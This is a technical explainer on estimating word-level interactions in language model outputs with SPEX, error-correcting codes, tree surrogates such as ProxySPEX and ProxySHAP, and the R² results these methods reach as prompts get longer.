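A bin with two coefficients of similar size is harder to resolve. Suppose the coefficient of {never, impress} were −2. The signs would still identify {never, fails}, but the sizes of the four shifted values would be 1, 5, 1 and 5, whereas a single coefficient would give four equal sizes. SPEX accepts a set only if its pattern of signs has a correlation above 0.9 with the values in the bin. If the correlation is computed as an ordinary cosine, it is 0.95 in the original example and 0.83 in this one, so SPEX would leave the bin unresolved for now.

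SPEX handles such collisions by sorting the coefficients three times, each time with new random switches. A switch with the set {fails}, for example, would put the two pairs in different bins. Once SPEX has found a term in one sorting, it subtracts that term from the corresponding bins of the other two. This may leave a single large coefficient in a bin that had two, so SPEX tries to decode the changed bins again. It stops when no bin yields another set. If several bins yield the same set in one round, SPEX averages their estimates of the coefficient.

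On a conference poster, Kang and colleagues compare this procedure to interference cancellation in radio, where a receiver decodes the strongest signal, subtracts it and then decodes the next one. They call the procedure message passing because each bin sends its estimate to the terms in it and receives corrections from them.

### Error-correcting codes

Flipping one word at a time takes one shift per word, so 400 words with 256 masks and three sortings would require more than 300,000 queries. SPEX needs only 45 shifts for 400 words because it takes them from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code.

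An error-correcting code protects a message, a string of zeros and ones, by adding check bits. Each check bit records whether a particular set of message bits contains an odd number of ones. If some bits flip during transmission, the pattern of violated checks identifies them. The BCH code that SPEX uses for a 400-word prompt holds up to 466 message bits and adds 45 check bits. It can correct up to five errors anywhere in the combined 511 bits.

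In SPEX, the message is the unknown set T, written as one bit per word, with a 1 for each word in the set. Each shift flips exactly the words used to compute one check bit. If the bin changes sign, T contains an odd number of these words, and the check bit is 1. The 45 shifts therefore give all the check bits, but the message is still unknown.

Kang and colleagues fill the gap with zeros. They give the decoder a message of all zeros followed by the 45 observed check bits. If T contains three words, the zeros are wrong in exactly three places, and the decoder treats these as transmission errors. Correcting them turns the string of zeros into T. Interference from other coefficients may also have reversed some of the observed signs, and these count as errors too. The guarantee is that decoding succeeds whenever

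(number of words in T) + (number of wrong signs) ≤ t,

where t is the number of errors that the code can correct, five in their experiments. A pair leaves room for three wrong signs, and a set of five words leaves room for none.

The decoder, the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, finds the errors by algebra, without trying the roughly 84 billion sets of up to five words. If a value is close to zero after a shift, its sign is uncertain, so when decoding fails, SPEX reverses the least certain signs and tries again. SPEX then checks that the decoded set belongs in the bin where it was found. A random wrong set would pass this check only once in 256 times.

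### How many queries this takes

The number of masks is at most C · 2^b · (p + 1), where C is the number of sortings, 2^b is the number of bins in each, p is the number of shifts, and the added 1 accounts for the unshifted masks. Since p is about t log₂ n, the total is roughly C · 2^b · t · log₂ n. With C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, a prompt of 216 to 466 words requires 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 queries.

| Words | Shifts (p) | Queries, b = 4 | Queries, b = 6 | Queries, b = 8 |
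|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 27 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 45 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 50 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

The ranges look odd because BCH codes come in fixed lengths. The 511-bit code can handle up to 466 words, so a prompt of 467 words requires the next code, which has 1,023 bits.

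Going from 400 to 800 words raises the number of queries by 11 percent, while the number of triples rises eightfold, from 10.6 million to 85 million. Kang and colleagues put the computing time of SPEX at roughly s · d · n, up to logarithmic factors, for n words and s terms of order at most d. Enumeration takes at least on the order of n^d. For short inputs, however, enumeration can be faster. An input of 14 words has only 16,384 masks, so running all of them takes less computation than SPEX at b = 8. Kang and colleagues note that enumeration is feasible when n and d are moderate, and that a more refined version of SPEX would choose between the two methods. They also observe that a LASSO on Fourier terms typically predicts the outputs better than the established methods that fit AND terms.

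Most of the computation in SPEX therefore goes to running the model. For a 400-word input, explaining a single output with 35,328 queries means processing 14 million words, counting placeholders. Butler and colleagues consider tens of thousands of runs prohibitive for large models, and their successor method, ProxySPEX, uses decision trees to reduce the number. SPEX has the advantage of fixing all masks in advance, so the queries can run in parallel.

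These counts come from the February 2025 preprint. Kang and colleagues published the method in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, with the same abstract, and their poster shows the same masking design and decoder. The poster differs slightly in one result, the advantage in R² over first-order methods on film reviews of 64 words or more. This is 0.09 to 0.19 on the poster, while the preprint's averages imply 0.12 to 0.21.

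### The earlier method with AND terms

In *Learning to Understand*, a predecessor of SPEX, Kang and colleagues search for Möbius coefficients. Like SPEX, their method sorts coefficients into bins, identifies the sets and subtracts what it finds, but it uses masks designed for AND terms. They divide the words into overlapping groups and mask whole groups at a time. A set's bin depends on which groups contain any of its words. To find out whether the set contains "never", they also mask "never", which removes every AND term containing that word and leaves the others unchanged. The bin's new value divided by its old one should therefore be exactly 0 if the set contains "never" and exactly 1 if it doesn't.

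Masking many words at once makes the search efficient. The idea comes from group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in the 1940s for finding soldiers with syphilis. Laboratories could mix blood samples from many soldiers and test the mixture, and one negative result cleared the whole group. Similarly, if a coefficient survives when fifty words are masked, its set contains none of those words. For K non-zero coefficients of order at most t, the number of queries needed is proportional to K t log n.

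The method's weakness is that computing the bins amplifies noise, just as computing a single Möbius coefficient does. With eight groups and an independent error of standard deviation σ in each output, the worst Möbius bin, for sets that touch all eight groups, has an error of 16σ, which is 256 times the σ/16 error in any Fourier bin. With this much noise, a ratio that should be 0 or 1 can take almost any value.

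Such errors arise even if a language model always returns the same number for the same masked prompt. The thousands of small coefficients outside the list of important terms also change the outputs, and an algorithm that looks only for large terms has to treat the combined effect of the small ones as noise. By Parseval's identity, the squares of all the small coefficients in the Fourier expansion add up to the variance that the large terms leave unexplained, and random switches spread this variance over the bins. The squares of Möbius coefficients do not add up to the variance in this way, because AND terms overlap. Whenever a mask keeps all the words of a set, it also keeps the words of every subset, so the corresponding terms are active together and an error in one affects the estimates of the others.

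The 2024 paper includes a version for noisy data, with a proof that it finds all the coefficients with high probability. But the proof assumes that noise enters the bins after the transform, with the same variance in each, so it leaves out the amplification that happens during the transform. The theorem also assumes that the important sets are random and that their coefficients are all equally large, although Kang and colleagues expect a lower limit on the coefficients' size to be enough in practice. They tested the noisy version on artificial functions with 500 inputs, and the method itself on real film reviews of only 17 to 38 words. Their slides for that year's NeurIPS conference list robustness in real-world models as an open problem.

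After the switch to an orthonormal basis, a single AND of five words can take up 32 places in the bins. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore return to AND terms in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*. Their algorithms choose each new mask based on earlier outputs. They repeatedly split the possible sets into two groups and discard a group when its coefficients sum to zero. The faster algorithm does not require the terms to be randomly placed. For s terms of order at most d, it needs a number of queries proportional to s d log(n/d), which is close to the theoretical minimum.

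This result is about exact learning, however. It assumes that no subset of the non-zero coefficients sums to zero, and the algorithms rely on a group's sum being exactly zero when the group is empty. A language model has thousands of small coefficients, so it would almost never produce a sum of exactly zero. Erginbas and colleagues demonstrate the method on networks from digital circuits and cell metabolism, where exact zeros are realistic.

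### Too many large coefficients

SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large, that each of these involves at most about five words, and that the remaining coefficients behave like random noise. No theorem establishes how well it recovers the terms when these assumptions hold. Kang and colleagues prove only the decoding condition for a single bin and leave the rest of the theory to future work. They built SPEX from a 2014 algorithm for this kind of sparse transform. The original algorithm failed on all of their problems. One can still work out roughly what SPEX returns when each assumption is false.

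Too many large coefficients crowd the bins. The table assumes that all large coefficients are equal in size and fall into the 256 bins at random.

| Large coefficients | Average per bin | Share that is alone in a bin in at least one sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 97% |
| 400 | 1.6 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 39 | almost none |

Subtraction helps with the intermediate cases because removing a term that SPEX has found can leave another term alone in a bin, where it can be identified. In the standard theory of such decoders, three sortings can resolve about 0.82 terms per bin if decoding is otherwise perfect, so the limit for 768 bins is about 630 terms. Nearly all terms are recoverable when their number is slightly below this limit, but above it decoding stalls with many still missing.

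Most of the scaling rules in the previous section would require more than this. If the number of terms grows as n^0.9, from a hundred at ten words to 2,800 at 400 words, SPEX would need b = 11 and about 283,000 queries. Growth as n^1.5 would require b = 14 and 2.3 million queries. These figures assume one Fourier coefficient per interaction, which is optimistic for AND terms.

If the function is too dense, the decoder rejects the crowded bins and returns the terms it could find, with no warning about the density. For the function with 79,800 equal pairs from the first section, each bin contains about 312 pairs and none stands out, so SPEX would probably return only the constant. A short list of terms is therefore evidence of sparsity only if the surrogate also predicts the outputs for new masks.

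### Interactions among six or more words

The code's decoder starts from a string of zeros and can correct at most five positions, so it can never return a term of order above five, meaning a set of more than five words. Reversing uncertain signs does not help it find larger sets, because the missing words alone already exceed the limit. Kang and colleagues set the limit at t = 5 because the order is below five most of the time. The terms SPEX finds are not a test of this choice, because they would be of low order for any model.

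What happens to a larger set is easiest to see in a small code. For the four words "never fails to impress", three shifts are enough to identify any single word:

| Word | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | − | − | + |
| fails | − | + | − |
| to | + | − | − |
| impress | − | − | − |

This code corrects one error, so t = 1. If the bin contains the pair {never, fails}, the signs of the two words multiply to + − −, which is the pattern for "to". The decoder therefore returns "to", and the correlation test cannot detect the mistake because the two patterns are identical.

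Such a mix-up is rare in the real code. With 45 shifts and 400 words, only about 0.4 percent of sign patterns decode to any set. Checking that the set belongs in its bin rejects all but one in 256 of these. An interaction among six or more words will therefore almost always be missing from the result, and will very rarely appear as a different interaction. Its variance remains unexplained, and it still disturbs the decoding of other terms in its bins.

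If a model responds only when ten particular words are all present, its response has 1,024 Fourier coefficients. SPEX could in principle find the 638 that belong to sets of at most five words. But each has a magnitude of only 1/1,024 of the full effect, so SPEX would find them only if almost nothing else influenced the output.

### Small coefficients that do not behave like noise

Noise limits which terms SPEX can find, even in the ideal case where it is spread evenly. Suppose the small coefficients have total variance W, spread evenly over the 256 bins, so that each bin receives about W/256. To reach a correlation of 0.9, a term must supply 81 percent of the squared value in its bin, so its own variance F(T)² must exceed about 1.7 percent of W. If the small coefficients hold 30 percent of the total variance, each term on the list must explain at least 0.5 percent of the total variance, and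 the other 70 percent can hold at most 140 such terms. With b = 6 there are a quarter as many bins, and the threshold rises to 2 percent.

Pure noise seldom produces false terms. Even if a set matched every sign in a bin of Gaussian noise, the correlation would be only about 0.8, because the sizes of the values would vary too much. SPEX's threshold is 0.9, so its typical error is to omit a real term.

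A few medium-sized coefficients in the same bin can disrupt decoding more than many tiny ones with the same total variance. SPEX reads all signs relative to the bin's unshifted value. Suppose a bin contains coefficients of 3, −2 and −2. Its unshifted value is −1, which has the opposite sign to the largest coefficient, so most shifts appear to give the wrong sign. This produces far more than the five errors that the code can correct. If two coefficients cancel exactly, the unshifted value is zero and there is nothing to compare the signs with.

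Each sorting uses new random switches, which usually separate coefficients that shared a bin in another sorting. The chance that two particular coefficients share a bin in all three sortings is about one in 17 million. But this protection requires enough bins with little in them. When a prompt produces hundreds of medium-sized coefficients, most bins in every sorting contain several, and the terms SPEX recovers depend partly on which random switches it drew. Running it again with new switches would show how many of the recovered terms are stable, but would take another 35,328 queries for a 400-word prompt.

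## Can tree models find the same interactions with fewer queries?

To save queries, ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trains a cheap substitute for the language model and looks for interactions in the substitute. The substitute consists of decision trees, whose Fourier coefficients one can compute exactly. The method has four steps:

1. Draw uniform masks and run the language model on each of them.
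2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the recorded outputs.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep only the largest.
4. Refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, if this improves predictions for held-out masks.

A decision tree sorts masks through a series of splits, each separating the masks that keep a particular word from those that hide it. The leaf at the end of each path holds one predicted value. Gradient boosting adds up many trees and fits each new one to the errors the earlier ones leave. Butler and colleagues try 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees with a maximum depth of three or five, or no limit, and choose the setting that best predicts held-out masks.

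For an input of n units, Butler and colleagues use α n log₂ n masks, with α between 2 and 8. A 400-word prompt takes 6,915 to 27,660 masks, and an 800-word prompt takes more than twice as many. SPEX needs only 11 percent more masks for the longer prompt if the number of bins stays the same. A fixed number of bins is enough only if the number of large terms stays about the same, whereas Butler and colleagues assume that it grows in proportion to n and call their formula a heuristic.

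### Reading the coefficients off a tree

The invented example with "never" and "fails" fits into a tree of depth two that splits on "never" at the top and on "fails" in both branches. If "never" is masked, the two leaves are 2 (with "fails" masked) and −2 (with "fails" kept). If "never" is kept, they are −1 and 3.

The calculation starts at the leaves and moves up. A leaf has only a constant term, its value. At a split, let a be the coefficient of a set T in the branch where the word is masked, and b its coefficient in the branch where the word is kept. Then

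coefficient of T = (a + b)/2, and coefficient of T with the split word added = (a − b)/2.

The split word's parity term is +1 in the first branch and −1 in the second, so the two coefficients combine to give a in the first branch and b in the second.

| Part of the tree | Constant | never | fails | never, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch with "never" masked | 0 | – | 2 | – |
| Branch with "never" kept | 1 | – | −2 | – |
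| Whole tree | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The last row matches the coefficients in the first section. For a boosted model, the algorithm does this for every tree and adds the results.

A tree of depth d has no terms above order d, because no path involves more than d words. The maximum depth therefore limits the order, like the five-word limit that Kang and colleagues build into SPEX. ProxySPEX, however, sets the maximum depth from the data and can also run without one. A single tree has at most 4^d non-zero coefficients. Together, 5,000 trees of depth five can have up to about five million, so the method keeps only the largest.

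### Why trees need a hierarchy

Standard algorithms build a tree greedily. At each node, they split on the word whose presence correlates most strongly with the output among the masks that have reached that node. In the example, "never" accounts for 6 percent of the variance and "fails" for none, so the top split is on "never". In each branch, "fails" then explains all the remaining variance. The algorithm finds the interaction between the two words, which accounts for 94 percent of the variance, only because "never" has a small effect of its own.

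If the coefficient of "never" were also zero, neither word would correlate with the output at the top of the tree. With enough masks, the other 398 words of a 400-word prompt would look just as promising, and the algorithm would pick a word more or less at random.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, formalize this observation as a theorem. They assume that all binary inputs are equally likely, as they are with uniform masks. The theorem depends on whether the function has the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its Fourier terms can be ordered so that each term adds at most one unit that no earlier term contains. For example, a function with terms on {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3} has the property even though it has no pair term, while a function whose only term is a pair lacks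 it.

If a function depends on a fixed number of units and has the property, a greedy tree needs a number of samples proportional to log n, except in special cases where coefficients cancel. Without the property, it needs a number exponential in n, even with noiseless outputs. Searching all possible trees would succeed with about log n samples in both cases, but is infeasible at this size. Tan and colleagues extend the negative result to random forests, which average many separately grown trees, and to other greedy ensembles.

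Small lower-order terms hinder a greedy tree nearly as much as missing ones. If the terms on {2} and {1, 2, 3} have coefficients of 1 and the term on {1} has a coefficient of α, the tree needs at least on the order of 1/α² samples. For α = 0.01, that is about 10,000 samples, more than ProxySPEX uses for a 400-word prompt at its smallest budget.

### Measuring the hierarchy

Butler and colleagues call interactions hierarchical if large high-order terms come with large terms on subsets of the same units. They take the k largest Fourier coefficients of a function and calculate three rates:

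- The direct subset rate takes each set on the list, removes one unit at a time and records what share of the resulting subsets are also on the list. It then averages these shares over all k sets.
- The staircase rate is the share of sets that one can build up unit by unit, starting from the empty set, with every intermediate set on the list.
- The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list.

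In the "never fails" example, the three largest coefficients belong to the pair, the constant and "never". The constant and "never" each score 1, and the pair scores 0.5 because only one of its two direct subsets is on the list, so the direct subset rate is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 83 percent. The staircase rate is 100 percent, because there is a path from the empty set to "never" and then to the pair. The strong hierarchy rate is 67 percent, because the pair doesn't count when "fails" is missing from the list.

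The staircase rate matters most for trees. If it is 100 percent, sorting the list by size gives an order in which every set adds one unit to an earlier set, so the listed terms have the merged-staircase property.

Butler and colleagues measured the rates on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, classified the sentiment of film reviews of 256 to 512 words. The second used CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image, with 60 to 85 image patches and words as units. The direct subset rate was above 80 percent at every list length they tried, and the staircase rate was close to 100 percent. The strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as the lists grew.

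The coefficients came from running SPEX with more and more masks until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9. SPEX does not use a hierarchy to find terms, so it could have returned isolated terms of up to five units if there had been many. The test is therefore fair for the terms that SPEX can find. But it leaves out inputs for which no short list of terms reaches an R² of 0.9, such as a prompt with thousands of medium-sized coefficients. It also leaves out all terms above order five and the variance that SPEX did not explain, which could be almost 10 percent. Neither DistilBERT nor CLIP generates text, so the rates for a model that answers questions about a long document are unknown.

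The rates also average over all orders, which makes them higher than they would be for interactions alone. A first-order term counts as fully hierarchical whenever the constant is on the list. Suppose 70 percent of the listed terms are first-order and the rest are pairs with only one of their two words on the list. The direct subset rate is then 85 percent and the staircase rate 100 percent, although half the pairs' direct subsets are missing. Separate rates for pairs, triples and larger sets would be more informative.

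Some of the hierarchy comes from the Fourier expansion itself. An AND of several words becomes a Fourier term on every subset of those words, so a single AND interaction scores 100 percent on all three measures. A high score therefore does not mean that the pairs inside a triple have AND interactions of their own. The expansion also suggests why tree models might suit language. If a model needs two facts to answer a question, keeping either one raises its average score over random masks, because the other is present half of the time.

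### Ten isolated terms

Butler and colleagues simulated a function without a hierarchy. They drew ten random sets of five units and gave each set a random Fourier coefficient between −1 and 1, with no other terms. This function is extremely sparse, but boosted trees fit it badly because none of the fifty or so units involved has any effect on average, and neither do pairs, triples or sets of four.

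For comparison, they built a second function from ten random sets of five and gave a random coefficient to every subset of each set, which produces up to 311 terms instead of ten. On this function, the boosted trees predicted far better than a linear surrogate, a random forest or a small neural network. Random forests are weak on such functions because each tree has to represent the whole sum, whereas boosting lets separate trees fit separate groups of terms.

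Unlike trees, SPEX should recover the ten isolated terms more easily than the function with 311 terms. Ten terms spread over 256 bins rarely collide, and five words are just within its decoder's limit, whereas 311 terms average more than one per bin. Neither method is better or needs fewer queries in every case, and running both on the same prompt would test their assumptions. If SPEX explained much more of the variance than well-fitted trees, isolated terms would be a likely reason.

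The simulation shows a limit of the method but not how often real prompts reach it. With an isolated parity term of order five, the effect of each word would reverse whenever one of the other four is added or removed. That is unusual for text, although a task such as checking whether a list contains an even number of errors might produce it.

### A tenth of the queries and 200 coefficients

On their conference poster, Butler and colleagues compare how many queries ProxySPEX and SPEX need to reach the same R². At three points on the curve for film reviews, ProxySPEX needs 12.8, 10.6 and 8.6 times fewer queries. For CLIP, the factors are 8.9, 9.0 and 6.7. They had already measured the hierarchy on these two models, so the saving is shown where the method's main assumption is known to hold reasonably well.

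The speed-up is smaller than the saving in queries, because fitting thousands of trees takes longer than running SPEX's decoder. Butler and colleagues report a speed-up of about three times for DistilBERT and five times for CLIP, the larger model. With a model of many billions of parameters, queries would take nearly all the time, so the speed-up should approach the saving in queries.

The truncation step bears most directly on sparsity. Butler and colleagues sorted the coefficients of the fitted trees by size and measured R² as they kept more of them. About 200 coefficients matched the R² of the full set, both for the film reviews and for CLIP. Their plots cover several query budgets.

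For a review of 256 to 512 words, 200 terms is fewer than one per word and a tiny fraction of the 32,640 to 130,816 possible pairs. A person could read such a list, although not quickly. Extrapolating from ten units would give a hundred terms if the number does not grow with length and 25,300 if it grows as n^1.5, so 200 is much closer to the first figure. The comparison is rough because the extrapolated figures count AND and OR terms that nearly reproduce every output.

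But the 200 coefficients match the trees, which only approximate the language model. If the trees have an R² of 0.8, the shortened list also has an R² of about 0.8, and the unexplained 20 percent of the variance could be spread over any number of terms. The fitting procedure also favours short lists, because a few thousand noisy outputs are not enough to identify thousands of small coefficients. Boosted trees pick up the terms that stand out and then stop improving on held-out masks. The finding therefore shows that the part of the output that the trees can predict is sparse, but whether the whole output is sparse depends on how large that part is.

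### Skipping the Fourier transform

ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, also fits trees but then uses them to estimate interaction indices, which score the joint effect of a set of units averaged over contexts. The joint effect in a given context is calculated like a Möbius coefficient, except that the other units in that context are kept as well. The Banzhaf interaction index averages this effect over all masks of the other units. For a set of k units, it equals (−2)^k times the Fourier coefficient. The Shapley interaction index averages first over contexts of the same size and then gives every size equal weight, so contexts with almost none or almost all of the other units count for much more than in the Banzhaf index.

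ProxySHAP computes these indices directly from the leaves. A leaf contributes only to sets whose units all lie on its path. If the path involves p units and the leaf has value c, its contribution to the Banzhaf index of a set of k units is

c · (−1)^u / 2^(p−k),

where u is the number of units in the set that the path requires to be masked. For "never" and "fails", the leaf values 2, −1, −2 and 3 take the signs +, −, − and +, which gives 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8. This is four times the pair's Fourier coefficient of 2, as it should be. Similar formulas cover the Shapley index and several others.

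The computation for one interaction is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. A tree of depth eight has at most 256 leaves, while the worst-case bound on its number of Fourier coefficients is 65,536. In tests on nine datasets, the direct method was between two and more than 10,000 times faster than using the Fourier coefficients, except for third-order interactions in trees of depth three on some large datasets, where the Fourier method was slightly faster.

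The larger benefit is that ProxySHAP does not need to truncate. The version of ProxySPEX that Thies and colleagues tested keeps the smallest set of coefficients that accounts for 95 percent of the sum of squares. As they raised this threshold towards 100 percent, its estimates approached those of ProxySHAP. Both methods used the same trees with default settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of truncation but does not include the tuning that Butler and colleagues recommend.

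Thies and colleagues also found that the best tree depth increased with the number of queries. For games with more than a thousand features, 2,000 trees of depth three beat the default of 100 trees of depth six at every query budget. Trees of depth three cannot contain terms above order three, even if the model has higher-order interactions. So if a tree surrogate of a long prompt has only low-order terms, the cause may be too few queries.

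### Correcting the trees' errors

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, point out that estimates from a tree surrogate can stay biased even with unlimited queries, because the chosen trees may not be able to represent the model. For example, trees of depth three cannot reproduce a fifth-order term.

ProxySHAP can correct this bias because the indices are additive:

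index of f = index of the trees + index of (f − trees).

The algorithm computes the first part exactly from the trees. For the second, it takes the trees' error on each mask it has queried, multiplies it by the mask's signed weight in the definition of the index, divides by the probability of drawing that mask, and averages the results. This is called maximum sample reuse because every query contributes to the estimate for every set. The corrected index is exact when the algorithm has queried all 2^n masks.

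The difficulty is the variance of this average. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, Thies and colleagues prove that it is at most of order

(largest error)² · n^(k−1) / (number of queries).

The power of n comes from a few rare masks with very large weights. For a pair of words in a 400-word prompt, the Shapley index gives a weight of 1/399 to the mask that hides only that pair, because no other mask hides the pair and keeps all the other words. ProxySHAP first draws the number of words to keep, with all 401 numbers equally likely, and then draws a random set of that size. It therefore draws this mask with a probability of one in 401 × 79,800. When the mask appears, the algorithm multiplies the error on it by about 80,000.

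In general, such a mask has a probability of about 1/n^(k+1) and a multiplier of about n^k, ignoring constants. It contributes the probability times the squared multiplier, or about n^(k−1), to the variance. Masks that keep only the set contribute the same amount, and intermediate masks contribute much less.

The exact expression in the proof gives a factor of about 830 for pairs in a 400-word prompt and 83,000 for triples. In the worst case, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the trees' largest error would take 83,000 queries for pairs and 8.3 million for triples. The bound strictly applies only if the masks used for the correction are separate from those used to fit the trees. Thies and colleagues use the same masks for both because splitting them gave worse estimates.

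This growth is specific to Shapley interactions. For Banzhaf interactions with uniform masks, every mask has the same multiplier, 2^k, and the factor is 4^k regardless of n. With ProxySHAP's sampling scheme, the factor is proportional to 4^k √n. The correction can stop helping even when the bound grows slowly. On tabular data with 35,000 queries, it stopped improving Banzhaf indices of pairs at about 35 features but still improved Shapley indices at 90.

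Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 units, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1), which is 160,000 for triples in a 400-word prompt. The correction also removes sparsity. It generally gives every set a non-zero index, so a corrected explanation of that prompt would list all 79,800 pairs. For prompts this long, ProxySHAP is in practice an uncorrected tree surrogate with a faster and more accurate way of extracting the indices.

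### Accurate indices and accurate predictions

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, where it usually had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the other estimators. Only one dataset is purely text. It contains film reviews classified by DistilBERT, and its inputs have 14 units. Inputs in the CLIP experiments have 60 to 72 units, made up of image patches and captions of about 10 to 30 tokens.

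The models that ProxySHAP explains are themselves boosted trees on every tabular dataset with more than 25 features, including the only three datasets with more than a thousand. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour a tree surrogate, but note that ProxySHAP also does well on other kinds of model. These include artificial functions with 70 or 90 units and ten or thirty random AND terms. Each AND term is isolated in the Möbius expansion but forms a complete hierarchy in the Fourier expansion, so this result does not conflict with the failure on ten isolated parity terms.

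Most of these tests measure the squared error of the indices relative to their true size, while R² measures how closely the surrogate fits the model's outputs. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Fumagalli and colleagues show that Shapley values depend only on odd-order Fourier terms. Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses trees to select such terms and then refits them. In the "never fails" example, a surrogate with only the constant and odd-order terms gives the correct Shapley values, 1 and 0, but its R² is 0.06 because it leaves out the pairwise term.

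The results on the 14-word film reviews show that the ranking of methods can also change. With 1,440 queries, Fumagalli and colleagues measured the mean squared error of the estimated Shapley values, which was 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an uncorrected tree surrogate. The error was 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a regression with only first-order terms, weighted so that it would give exact Shapley values if it used every mask. It was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for OddSHAP and 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ for trees with a residual correction. A first-order regression can thus estimate Shapley values better than uncorrected trees, although it cannot represent interactions.

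Good predictions do not guarantee good indices either. On one table with 85 features, Thies and colleagues discarded more than 48 percent of the coefficients while keeping 99.9 percent of the sum of their squares. By Parseval's identity, this barely changes the predictions for uniform masks, yet the estimated Shapley interactions were hardly better than when more coefficients were discarded. Uniform masks of a 400-word prompt nearly always keep between 170 and 230 words, whereas the Shapley index gives half of its weight to contexts with fewer than about 100 words or more than about 300. Many small coefficients can cancel when about half the words are kept but add up when very few or nearly all are kept.

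CLIP is the only model with text inputs on which ProxySHAP's output reconstruction has been tested. There, ProxySHAP needed far fewer queries than ProxySPEX to reach the same R². However, Thies and colleagues compute R² without subtracting the mean, which can give a poor surrogate a high score. For text of hundreds of words, the evidence on reconstruction comes from SPEX and from ProxySPEX, which predicts the outputs for new masks better than a linear surrogate does.

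## How much of the output variance do low-order terms capture as inputs grow?

Kang and colleagues measured R² on three tasks with inputs from 8 units to more than a thousand. For film reviews of 256 to 511 words, a surrogate with one effect per word explains an average of 62 percent of the variance in a small classifier's output, and SPEX explains 76 percent with about a hundred terms. When a language model answers questions about paragraphs of the same length, the averages are only 44 and 48 percent.

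### Three tasks and two models

In the first task, DistilBERT classifies film reviews, and each word is a unit. The other two tasks use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a generative model with three billion parameters, which Kang and colleagues ran at reduced (8-bit) precision. In DROP, a reading test, the questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and each word of the paragraph is a unit. In HotpotQA, each question combines facts from several Wikipedia articles, and each sentence is a unit.

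For each text, Kang and colleagues trained every method on the same number of masks, from 16,128 for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for the longest. They tested each surrogate on 10,000 new random masks per text and averaged R² over the texts in each length group. With that many test masks, the error in a single text's R² is below about one percentage point, so the choice of texts adds much more uncertainty.

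There are 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups. DROP and HotpotQA contribute 100 texts each, but Kang and colleagues do not say how many are in each group. For DROP, their appendix lists two groups of very short paragraphs that are missing from their results table, and it omits the table's group of 256 to 511 words.

The first-order column in the table below gives the R² of their Banzhaf baseline, a regression with a constant and one coefficient per unit.

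| Model | Task | Unit | n | First-order R² | SPEX R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | word | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | word | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | word | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | word | 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | word | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | word | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
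| DistilBERT | Film reviews | word | 512–1,023 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | word | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DROP | word | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DROP | word | 64–127 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DROP | word | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DROP | word | 256–511 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DROP | word | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
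| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA | sentence | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA | sentence | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA | sentence | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA | sentence | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Only three of the 17 rows, those for DROP at 128 words or more, concern a generative language model with hundreds of units. The longest HotpotQA prompts probably contain more than a thousand words but at most 127 units.

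As inputs grow, the first-order share falls from 0.84 to 0.59 for film reviews but rises from 0.29 to 0.48 for DROP and from 0.38 to 0.53 for HotpotQA. The R² of SPEX falls steadily for film reviews, while for DROP it fluctuates and is highest, at 0.67, in the middle of the length range. Each length group contains different texts and the table has no standard errors, so some of these changes may be due to chance. For example, if R² had a standard deviation of 0.2 among 20 paragraphs, the group's average would have a standard error of 0.045. Cutting the same paragraphs to several lengths would separate the effect of length from differences between texts.

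In their 2026 plain-language account, Butler and colleagues write that on short reviews SPEX matches methods that list every interaction, and that it "uniquely retains this performance as the context scales to thousands of features". The table supports the weaker claim that SPEX stays ahead of first-order surrogates at every length. Between the shortest and longest groups, its R² on film reviews drops by 0.29 and its lead shrinks on all three tasks, including from 0.29 to 0.07 on DROP and from 0.49 to 0.10 on HotpotQA.

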